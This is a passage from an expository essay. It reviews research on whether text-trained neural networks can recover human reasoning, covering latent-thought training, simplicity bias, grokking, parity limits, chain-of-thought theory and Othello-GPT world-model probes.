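Multiplication is also an unusually easy case, because people know a complete procedure for it and every answer is either right or wrong. Demski rejected the reading of "human knowledge" as only what people have written down, observing that a calculator would then count as slightly creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before. Nobody has a comparable procedure for inventing a useful concept. A corpus contains only a modest number of examples of people doing it, and most of the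 steps are missing from each.

### Putting the thoughts back

A learner might be able to guess the reasoning a text leaves out and keep the guesses that best explain the text. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The paper treats web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and calls the unstated background and reasoning steps "latent thoughts".

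Their first experiment used TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. They took 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages and split each page into chunks of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, then wrote "thoughts" for each chunk, meaning the reasoning and background knowledge that might lie behind it. These thoughts added about 1.1 billion tokens. In the training text, they sometimes placed a thought before its chunk, to teach TinyLlama to use thoughts, and sometimes after it, to teach TinyLlama to infer them.

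Ruan and colleagues compared the result with three alternatives, training each for about eight billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Eight billion different tokens of the same kind | 11.2 | 13.3 |
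| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Adding the thoughts helped more than training on 16 times as much original text. The paraphrases also contained GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, so the gap between the last two rows suggests that it helps to keep the thoughts distinct from the text but paired with the passages they belong to. When Ruan and colleagues instead mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of text, the GSM8K score fell from 33.6 to 20.2.

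This is good evidence that unstated steps are valuable to a learner, but poor evidence that a learner can recover them from text, because a stronger model supplied them. The thoughts it supplied were also much tidier than human thinking. For a page about a statistical method, GPT-4o-mini added an explanation of why the data must be centred on zero. A good teacher might have written that, but it doesn't record what the author was thinking or restore the false starts that Benson-Tilsen says are missing.

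A second experiment relied less on the stronger model. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts only for a starting set of 240 million tokens. The small model then wrote its own thoughts for a further 1.92 billion tokens. For each chunk X it proposed four thoughts, and a random draw picked one, with each thought Z weighted by

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

The top of the fraction is large when the thought is probable in itself and makes the chunk probable. This is close to the trade-off between description length and fit in Solomonoff's theory. If one thought costs 20 bits and leaves a loss of 30 bits on the chunk, its total is 50. If another costs 40 bits and leaves 15, its total is 55, so the first gets 32 times the weight. (The bottom of the fraction corrects for how readily the model proposes each thought once it has seen the chunk, and the example assumes that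 this is the same for both.)

Ruan and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the corpus with the selected thoughts, used it to write better thoughts, and repeated the cycle. MATH scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off, although a fourth round still helped when they gave the models extra practice on problems of the same type. The models did better than others trained on the raw text alone for the same number of tokens. Choosing among eight thoughts worked better than choosing among four.

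The only test of these thoughts was how well they accounted for what people had written, not whether they were correct, so the text itself must contain some information about the steps its writers left out. A thought that predicts a passage may not be the one its writer had, but the better MATH scores suggest that the guesses were useful on new problems.

These results call for caution because the cycle began with GPT-4o-mini's examples, the model was small, and the text was mostly mathematical. Scores on the school word problems also fell over the rounds, though they stayed above those of the models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematics made the model worse at understanding ordinary language, since the decline disappeared with extra practice on word problems.

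A model can also acquire useful mechanisms from text that records no human thought. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training transformers on sequences generated by simple, explicit algorithms improved their algorithmic reasoning, and that the abilities improved depended on the kind of sequence. This supports the reply that a learner needn't copy human thinking, but such specific benefits fall short of general reasoning.

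### Which documents matter for an answer

If models mostly stored answers, the documents that led a model to a correct answer should contain that answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for those documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They searched a sample of five million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, from the models' pretraining data.

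The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Doing this five million times would take far too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues used a mathematical approximation. They tested the approximation in a smaller experiment by removing the documents it ranked highest from a model's later training data. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

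The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations. For each question, they ranked all five million documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

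For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often explained the method. A formula or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

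A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. We would expect this if the model had learned a procedure, as in the multiplication example. Some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted, but it was mostly absent among questions that looked similar and required no reasoning.

The result is evidence against the idea that models only look up answers, at least for simple mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about unwritten thinking, because people have printed the formula for a slope thousands of times and the models only needed to learn a procedure that was already written down. The correlations were also mostly absent between different kinds of reasoning question. If the models had a general method for all of them, these measurements showed little sign of it.

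Ruis and colleagues raised another possible explanation, that their tiny sample of the pretraining data might have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. They thought this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant and partly because simple arithmetic is common. They also ignored the effect of the models' later training, and they chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80 per cent, so the study describes how models handle problems they can already solve.

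Some of the missing working may be on question-and-answer sites. Ruis and colleagues found that documents from Stack Exchange, a group of such sites, were about ten times as common among the documents most influential for reasoning as chance would predict. People who post there often describe what they have tried and why it failed, and others correct them. These exchanges preserve some false starts that a textbook would remove, but Ruis and colleagues don't say whether that explains the sites' influence.

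### Is language itself a medium of thought?

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that the brevity of text, though it loses information, is also what makes text so useful to a learner. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes. "The glass fell off the table" keeps the facts that people care about and omits details such as the pattern on the carpet. Omitting so many details leaves far fewer possible continuations to consider, which makes inference feasible for a computer.

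Rothschild's evidence is that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many domains, such as number, location and other people's goals. He denies that systems trained on video or board games fail to do so merely because their designers wanted them for narrower tasks. If he is right, a system trained to predict text learns more than how people word their thoughts, because language already divides the world into pieces that are convenient to reason with.

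The comparison can't show that language makes the difference, since language models also differ from other systems in what they train on and how much of it people have already sorted and explained. Rothschild also asks only for reasonably good inferences that go beyond memorisation across a wide range of subjects. A system could meet this modest standard without forming any new concepts.

Rothschild's argument bears on the unwritten-process problem if people do much of their thinking in words, because a person who works through a problem on paper would then leave a partial record of the thinking itself. Rothschild thinks the success of language models makes a large role for language in human thought more plausible, but he leaves open how far language shapes our abilities. But at least one person Hadamard questioned, Albert Einstein, said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking and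 that he had to search for them at a later stage.

Text leaves out many details of the world, but as Rothschild emphasises, reasoning rarely needs them. It also leaves out steps of thought that are often needed, as Benson-Tilsen complains. A learner that starts from text gets a convenient set of concepts but little information about how people formed them.

### Contact with the world

Text may also lack a connection between words and the things they refer to. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

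Their argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that form is the observable text, while meaning is the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model trains only on form, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning. Christopher Potts and colleagues, writing in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), thought such scepticism might be premature. They found it far from obvious that models trained in this way could achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

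The octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a language model can learn from a large corpus containing thousands of descriptions of bears, sticks and fights. A model trained on them might give useful advice without ever having seen a bear. Its knowledge would be second-hand, but that doesn't settle whether it could use the knowledge to solve a new problem.

Statements in a text can also connect expressions to their values. A programmer who writes a test asserting that two expressions are equal usually expects the test to pass, so a reader learns something about what the expressions mean. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner with unlimited computing time could learn about meaning from such clues. Their learner could choose any two expressions and any context, and find out whether the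 expressions had the same value there.

They proved that this is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. It isn't always enough if values depend on context. In their counterexample, a program reports whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. If the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the report has always been "true", M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. Whatever finite set of values the learner tries, it can't distinguish an infinite M from one just above the largest value tried.

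The proof requires perfect performance for every possible n. If programs used only numbers up to a million, the learner could find out all it needed about M in about 20 checks by halving the range each time. A person limited to the same checks would also fail in the unlimited case, so the theorem seems to be as much about finite evidence as about text. Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language is harder still, but say they have proved nothing about it.

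The more practical worry is that text may not show what causes what, as with the doctors' notes, from which no one could tell whether bats or damp barns were to blame. A model might still learn from other texts how people settle such questions, for instance by changing one factor at a time. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) suggests that this is possible in principle. In its experiments, systems that learned only from records of others' actions could learn strategies for finding causes and use them once they could act. Including explanations in the data helped them do this.

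The paper doesn't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, which can be much more efficient for people, animals and machines. It also leaves open whether the result would hold in less simplified settings.

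## Can network training find the simple explanation?

Solomonoff's ideal learner gives a weight to every hypothesis, but a neural network has only one set of parameters at a time. Training starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of text, then makes the changes that lower it. This procedure does not measure description length. Even if a corpus favours general reasoning over every shallow rival, training could still produce a rival, either because it does not favour simple explanations or because no series of small improvements leads to general reasoning.

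### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Large networks can usually fit their training data in a huge number of ways. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, each with two possible answers, so there are $2^{128}$ different functions. If a network trains on the answers for 64 of the combinations, $2^{64}$ functions fit them perfectly, and these include every possible set of answers for the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better on the remaining combinations than by tossing a coin.

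Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed in 2018 that networks do better because many parameter settings produce the same function. If we set a network's parameters at random, some functions turn up far more often than others. According to Mingard and colleagues, the 2018 work found that a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. The reason may resemble the padding argument for short programs. A simple function probably needs only a few parameters to have particular values, so a large share of settings produce it.

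Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so both teams measured how much a standard compression method shortened a function's table of answers. But the 2018 team couldn't change the networks' preference for simplicity by much, so they couldn't show that it was the reason trained networks predict well.

Mingard and colleagues found that drawing the initial parameters from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions in one kind of network. They measured this by sampling 100 million parameter settings of a ten-layer network. Then they trained networks with strong and weak preferences until each got all 64 training answers right. When the true function was simple, the networks with the stronger preference made significantly fewer errors on the other 64 inputs. Both kinds did badly when the function was very complex.

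The preference has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose a function's probability halves with every two extra bits. Going from 50 to 100 bits then multiplies the number of functions by $2^{50}$ but divides the probability of each by only $2^{25}$, so the network would be about 33 million times as likely to produce a function of 100 bits as one of 50. In the networks with the widest initial range, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the networks mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them. With the narrowest range, the probability fell fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions, as it does under Solomonoff's prior.

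Widening the initial range also made networks worse at classifying new photographs and handwritten digits. This is good evidence that ordinary networks start with a useful preference for simplicity. But the compression method detects only fairly obvious patterns. A short program for a good cipher can fill a table with answers that no practical compression method can shorten, so the cipher counts as complex on this measure. The experiments therefore show a preference for functions with fairly obvious patterns, which isn't quite the same as a preference for functions with short programs. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further preferences that training adds.

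A preference for simplicity can lead a network away from the right explanation. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that took nature millions of years to solve is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a simple system seems to solve such a problem, it has probably found a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. Solomonoff's learner would also begin with shortcuts, but it would drop each one once the shortcut's extra loss exceeded its saving in length. A network has to reach the longer explanation by gradient descent.

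### What next-token training rewards

Training on sequences may add its own pressure towards simplicity. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, explain this through prequential coding, a way to compress data with a learning program. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the program. The sender encodes each item using the program's current probabilities, and both copies learn from that item before the sender encodes the next. The receiver can recover the whole dataset without being sent the finished model. The number of bits sent is the sum of the program's log losses on the items, each measured before the program learns from that item.

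Suppose that 100 yes-or-no labels follow a rule. A learner that guesses blindly until it finds the rule after ten labels needs about ten bits to encode all 100. If the rule is more complicated and takes 60 labels to find, the learner needs about 60 bits. It ends up predicting perfectly in both cases, but the total is lower for the simpler rule. The prequential total therefore reflects the complexity of what the program learned as well as how well it fits the data.

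Language models can also learn from a prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists a few invented words with their translations, a model may work out how the invented language forms plurals. Next-token training adds up the loss on each token given the tokens before it, and Elmoznino and colleagues point out that this sum is a prequential total. Training on many different sequences therefore rewards a network for finding a good rule early in each one, which is easiest if it tries simple rules first.

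They tested the idea by training the same network design in two ways. One version read some examples and predicted the answer to a new question, as in ordinary next-token training. The other predicted the answer to a question already among the examples. Given 15 noisy points from a curve, the second version fitted a wiggly line that followed the noise, while the ordinary version fitted a simpler line closer to the true one. The ordinary version did better when there were few examples, but the difference disappeared when there were many. The theory predicts this, since a large amount of data rules out most complicated mistakes anyway.

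Their experiments with the code-breaking game Mastermind show how far a real network can fall short of this objective. The hidden code had eight digits from 1 to 6, and each guess was scored with two numbers based on how many digits were right. There are about 1.7 million possible codes, so a code takes only about 21 bits to describe, and a dozen or so guesses probably contain enough evidence to identify it. Yet given many guesses, an in-context learner did worse than a network trained by gradient descent on that one code. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the in-context learner has only one pass through its layers to fit the examples, while gradient descent can continue as long as necessary. Network design also made a large difference, and no design was best at every task.

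GPT-4 did even worse, although it received a description of the game. Its predictions had a higher loss than those of a method that ignored the guesses and predicted replies from how often each had come up. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test used its probabilities directly without letting it write out any reasoning, so we can't infer much from the result about what newer models can do with a chain of thought. But it shows that training on a large, varied corpus doesn't guarantee good learning from examples of an unfamiliar rule.

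The theory also concerns the rule a network infers from a prompt, and doesn't imply that the network's own parameters have a short description. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many different datasets prevents the network from memorising any one of them, but the network could still consist of thousands of separate methods for different kinds of prompt.

### From memorised answers to a rule

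A network that has memorised its training data may still find a simple rule later. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 96, for example, 3 − 5 = 95. The networks soon got every training example right, but their accuracy on other examples stayed near chance for a long time, then rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Training accuracy could not improve any further, so something else must have moved the networks from stored answers to the rule.

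In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the network was becoming simpler. They trained a 48-layer transformer on this kind of arithmetic and estimated the complexity of its parameters at different stages. For each estimate, they rounded every parameter to one of four values, cut the tables of parameters into small blocks, and gave a block a low score if short random programs often produce it. The total score stayed high while the network memorised answers, then fell steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when accuracy on new examples rose. By the end, the network represented the 97 numbers as points on a ring, the natural picture of modular arithmetic, and skipping its middle layers hardly affected its answers.

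The two changes happened together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Zhang and colleagues built a simplified model that also generalises late, but they gave it an explicit penalty for complexity, and they present their explanation of real networks as a hypothesis. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, may be one source of pressure towards simplicity. But it can't be the only cause of grokking, because *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) mathematically analyses a simple setting where grokking occurs without it. The same paper distinguishes learning a useful feature from reaching high accuracy on new examples, so similar delays can have different causes.

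Networks also don't always memorise first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorise the same amount of information when the answers were random. The smaller transformers learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they showed no delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. Larger ones memorised faster, and grokking began at roughly the size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule.

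With a circle of 113 numbers, half of all the division problems makes 6,328 examples, whose answers take about 43,000 bits to store. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.8 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise all the answers. Yet some transformers with more parameters than this learned the rule without delay. Whether there was a delay depended on how long memorising took. According to the formula they fitted, a network takes about 37 passes through the data to memorise answers that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise answers that fill half of it.

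The amount of data needed to cover the circle grows much faster than the circle, so larger circles should favour the rule over memorisation. Song and Ye predicted from their formulas that beyond about 168 numbers, no transformer of any size would consistently memorise first. They checked this with circles of 197 and 199 numbers, and no transformer size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This helps the case for text, because no network can memorise more than a small part of a very large and varied corpus. But general reasoning, unlike modular division, may not have a compact rule that gradient descent can find.

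Pretraining also differs from these experiments because a model may read most passages only once. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in language models with 35 to 130 million parameters, trained on about 200 million tokens from web pages. They tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence, such as "the dogs bark", a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "the dogs barks". They then split the tests by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

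On five points of grammar, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy first on phrases that had appeared in the training text and later on phrases that had not. The delay was rarely as long when the researchers divided the tests at random into groups of the same sizes. This suggests that models can learn particular phrases first and extend the pattern later, even without going over the same text many times. However, Muckatira and colleagues selected grammar tests on which they could measure a transition, and dropped a sixth point of grammar that showed no delay. Phrases in the training text may contain more common words, which could explain part of the difference. Agreement between a noun and its verb is also a much smaller thing to discover than a procedure for reasoning.

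### Training on random programs

Researchers can try to train a general prior into networks instead of hoping they already have one that is general enough. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024 by feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer and training a network to predict the output. Random bits favour short programs, so the training data follow something close to Solomonoff's prior. Bloem says in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) that the resulting networks approximate Solomonoff induction.

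Bloem uses a well-known comparison to explain why random data can be useful. A monkey at a typewriter has to get every letter of Shakespeare right by luck, while a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is shorter than the plays because English has structure. Passing random data through a computer adds such structure, and some of the patterns may be useful for many other tasks.

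Bloem used randomly initialised neural networks in place of programs. He fed random characters into one network, fed its output into another, and so on, then trained a transformer to predict the results. He proved that enough repetitions can imitate any program that runs for a limited number of steps. But the guarantee gets weaker as the computation gets longer. If one random network in 1,000 performs any given step of the required program, each step adds a penalty of about ten bits, so a program that runs for a million steps starts with a penalty of about ten million bits. Levin's measure would add only 20 bits for the same running time.

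Bloem's transformer was trained without any real data, but it predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger versions did better. On some datasets it beat a method that predicts each character from the few before it, but it didn't on others, even though Bloem had designed them so that a better solution existed.

The benefits did carry over to real text and code. A transformer trained first on random computation learned faster from real data and generalised better. This suggests that part of what a model learns from a corpus is general structure that it could also learn elsewhere. But the transformer still needed real data to learn language, and faster learning falls far short of general reasoning. In terms of the break-even calculation, training on random programs can bring a network's prior closer to a useful hypothesis, but this result doesn't show that training on text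 will cover the remaining distance.

### Short rules that training cannot reach

Some rules are so hard to find that a preference for simplicity doesn't help. For example, suppose a lamp has 100 switches. Flipping any switch in a hidden set turns the lamp on or off, and the other switches do nothing. The lamp's state therefore depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in the hidden set are up. Computer scientists call this a parity function.

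Someone in the room could find the hidden set by flipping each switch once. A learner that only reads records of random switch settings and the lamp's state for each has a harder task. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets, but each record rules out about half of those that remain, so slightly more than 100 records are usually enough. A program that solves simultaneous equations could find the set from these records almost immediately.

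Gradient descent does extremely badly on the same records. Malach (2023) explains in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that variants of gradient descent need a number of steps that grows like $2^n$ for n switches. At $10^{18}$ steps per second, $2^{100}$ steps would take about 40,000 years. If a learner has 49 of 50 switches right, its predictions agree with the lamp exactly half the time, no better than if it had all of them wrong. The loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no indication of which way to move, as in Christiano's game with encrypted moves.

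Parity is much easier when the hidden set is small. If the set contains three switches, there are only 161,700 possible sets, and trying them all is quick. Mistakes in the records make the problem harder for every known method. If one in ten recorded lamp states is wrong, solving simultaneous equations no longer gives the answer, and nobody has found a fast alternative.

Ciphers are an even stronger example. Suppose a learner knows how a cipher works but not its 128-bit secret key. A few messages with their encrypted versions are enough to determine the key. But if the cipher is good, no method of finding the key is much faster than trying keys one at a time, which would take about five trillion years on average at $10^{18}$ keys per second. If a learner could efficiently find every rule that a computer can run quickly, it could break every such cipher. Malach cites a 1984 result that no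 learner can efficiently find all such rules from inputs and outputs alone.

People can't learn these functions from examples either, so the results don't rule out a network that reasons as well as people do. Their relevance depends on how closely learning to reason resembles learning parity. Partial understanding often helps in predicting people's reasoning, so gradient descent probably has some signal to follow in learning reasoning as a whole. But some parts of reasoning may be useful only when complete, and those would be hard for gradient descent to find even if their descriptions were very short.

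### Long procedures and fixed depth

A network may also be unable to carry out a procedure in the time available. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, however hard the problem is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

Some long procedures don't need many layers. A network can find out whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are up by combining the switches in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Other procedures have no known shortcut like this. One example is to take a number, square it, divide by the product of two secret primes, keep the remainder, and repeat a million times. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to do the squarings one after another, so a network with 100 layers has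 no known way to reach it in one pass.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023 by proving that a fairly small circuit of fixed depth can compute whatever a transformer of limited numerical precision computes in one pass. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that some fast step-by-step procedures have no such circuit. If they are right, training can't teach such a transformer to run those procedures in one pass on inputs of every length. Demski's example of deeply nested parentheses illustrates the same kind of limit.

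The limit is higher when a model can write out intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a calculation can continue across many passes. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, it can carry out up to 100,000 stages of calculation in sequence. In the example with the secret primes, it could write down each remainder before squaring it.

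### Learning from written steps

Written steps make procedures easier to learn as well as to run. Suppose the records of the lamp also list a running result. The first entry shows whether the first switch in the hidden set is up. Each later entry adds one more switch from the set, and it differs from the previous entry only if that switch is up. A learner can explain each entry using just the previous entry and one of the 100 switches. If the hidden set has 50 switches, the learner has to consider about 5,000 possibilities in total instead of $2^{100}$.

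Malach proved a general version of this observation. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training sequences from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate the function. The predictor is linear, so it multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and picks the token with the highest total. Such a predictor can't compute even the parity of two switches in one step.

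The proof breaks the function into small operations, each of which only checks whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Every training sequence lists the input, then the result of each operation in order, then the answer. Since the inputs and output of every operation appear in the sequence, the predictor can learn each operation separately, and learning a single one is easy. The trained predictor then writes the results one by one until it reaches the answer.

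Malach concludes that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, then in theory a simple next-token predictor could learn to do so from suitable data. That data would be transcripts of the program at work, with every intermediate result written down, so somebody would already need the program or a record of its operations. The theorem gives no guarantee for a corpus that leaves out most of those operations, as Benson-Tilsen says human writing does.

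Malach measures this requirement by length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens that a type of predictor needs for a given set of functions. Using fewer tokens usually makes each step harder to learn. If the hidden set contains all 100 switches and each step combines two values, the calculation takes 99 steps, and each step has at most about 20,000 possible pairs, counting both the switches and the earlier results. If each step combines ten values, 11 steps are enough, but there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches from 100. Skipping steps in a written explanation can therefore make an easy learning problem infeasible.

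Malach also tested the idea on multiplication. He trained a network with 775 million parameters on pairs of four-digit numbers, with the working written out. The network had no attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. On pairs it hadn't seen in training, it got 96.9 per cent of the products exactly right. GPT-4, a much more capable model, had scored about 5 per cent in an earlier test of the same task. The data evidently mattered more than the design of the network. But he trained it on three quarters of all four-digit pairs and tested it only on the rest, so the result doesn't show that the network could multiply longer numbers. The training data also spelled out every step, which most human text doesn't.

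### Joining neighbouring facts

A corpus may still support long chains of reasoning without containing a complete one. Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman proposed an explanation in *Why think step by step?* (2023). People usually write about things that are close together in subject, time or place, so a text shows how each thing relates to its neighbours. A model can connect things that never appear in the same document by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

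Take four events in a valley: heavy rain overnight (A), a high river (B), a closed bridge (C) and a late postal delivery (D). Some documents mention A and B together, some mention B and C, and some mention C and D. None mentions any other pair. Suppose each event happens on half of all days, and neighbouring events match 90 per cent of the time. For instance, the river is high with probability 0.9 if it rained heavily and 0.1 if it didn't.

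Someone now asks a model how likely a late delivery is after heavy rain. The model has never seen A and D together, so if it has to answer at once, it may well fall back on the overall frequency of late deliveries, which is 0.5. If it goes through the intermediate events, it can use what it has learned about each pair of neighbours. After rain, the river is high with a probability of 0.9. The bridge is then closed with a probability of

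$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82,$$

where the second term covers the days when the river is low but the bridge is closed anyway. In the same way, the probability of a late delivery is

$$0.82\times 0.9+0.18\times 0.1=0.756.$$

A model could get the same answer by writing down a guess about the river, then the bridge, then the delivery. Over many attempts, about 76 per cent would end in a late delivery. If the events really form a chain, this estimate lowers the expected loss on the question from 1 bit to about 0.8.

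Prystawski and colleagues proved that a simple learner trained on neighbouring pairs from a chain of events makes more accurate estimates when it goes through the intermediate events. They then trained transformers on data from more complicated networks of related variables, showing them only some of the variables at a time. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables shown together were closely related. Training on these closely related groups and then reasoning in steps required much less data than training on all the variables at once. The result fits Abreu and colleagues' experiment, in which writing down the intermediate fact helped a model combine two others.

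The answer of 0.756 depends on the assumption that rain affects the post only through the river and the bridge. If the post office sends its vans out early whenever it rains, the true probability could be much lower, and every document about neighbouring events would look the same. A learner that prefers short descriptions could reasonably guess a simple chain, but the corpus contains no direct evidence for it.

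The model also has to decide which neighbour to write next. Heavy rain is related to the river, flooded cellars, umbrella sales and cancelled football matches. If every event has 20 neighbours, there are 8,000 paths of three links and about ten trillion paths of ten. As with choosing which facts to combine, the model can use the corpus to practise only on paths that people have already followed.

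## When a simple rule lies behind the data, do networks learn it?

Nobody can check whether a language model has recovered the process that produced human text, because nobody has a full description of that process. Researchers instead study small artificial worlds whose rules they wrote themselves. They train a network on data from such a world, then examine its internals or give it a new task, and compare the result with the true rule. The work on grokking showed that networks trained on modular arithmetic can move from memorizing answers to learning the rule. Results in richer worlds are mixed.

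### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, in order. To tell which moves are legal, a reader has to work out where the discs are and what colour each is now, and some will have changed colour several times.

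In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists, from games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The network started with random parameters and no information about the rules or the shape of the board. It received each move only as one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the central four, which discs occupy from the start. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

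Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. Its error rate on the removed games was 0.02 per cent. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new to the network.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read some fact from the numbers passing between two layers, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. After the seventh layer, the more flexible of their two kinds of probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so the trained network, rather than the probe, must have done most of the tracking of the discs.

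A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might never use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the numbers inside the network until the probe's reading for one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The training data contained no such boards, so this is strong evidence that the network calculates legal moves from something like a board.

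Simpler probes, which can only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add them up, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that the simpler probes had failed because they were looking for black and white. A simple probe can work if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead. Storing the board this way is convenient because one rule of capture then covers both players.

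The finding also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples. The features were very similar across models, so the data probably determines them more than the design does.

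### Enough of the board for the next move

A network can use an internal representation of the Othello board to predict moves, yet be unable to use it for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by examining how a trained network generalises from a little new data. For example, they gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network a little further on some of the labelled games. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. If the network represents games as positions, it should give both lists of moves the same label, whatever that label is. It should also be able to give different positions different labels.

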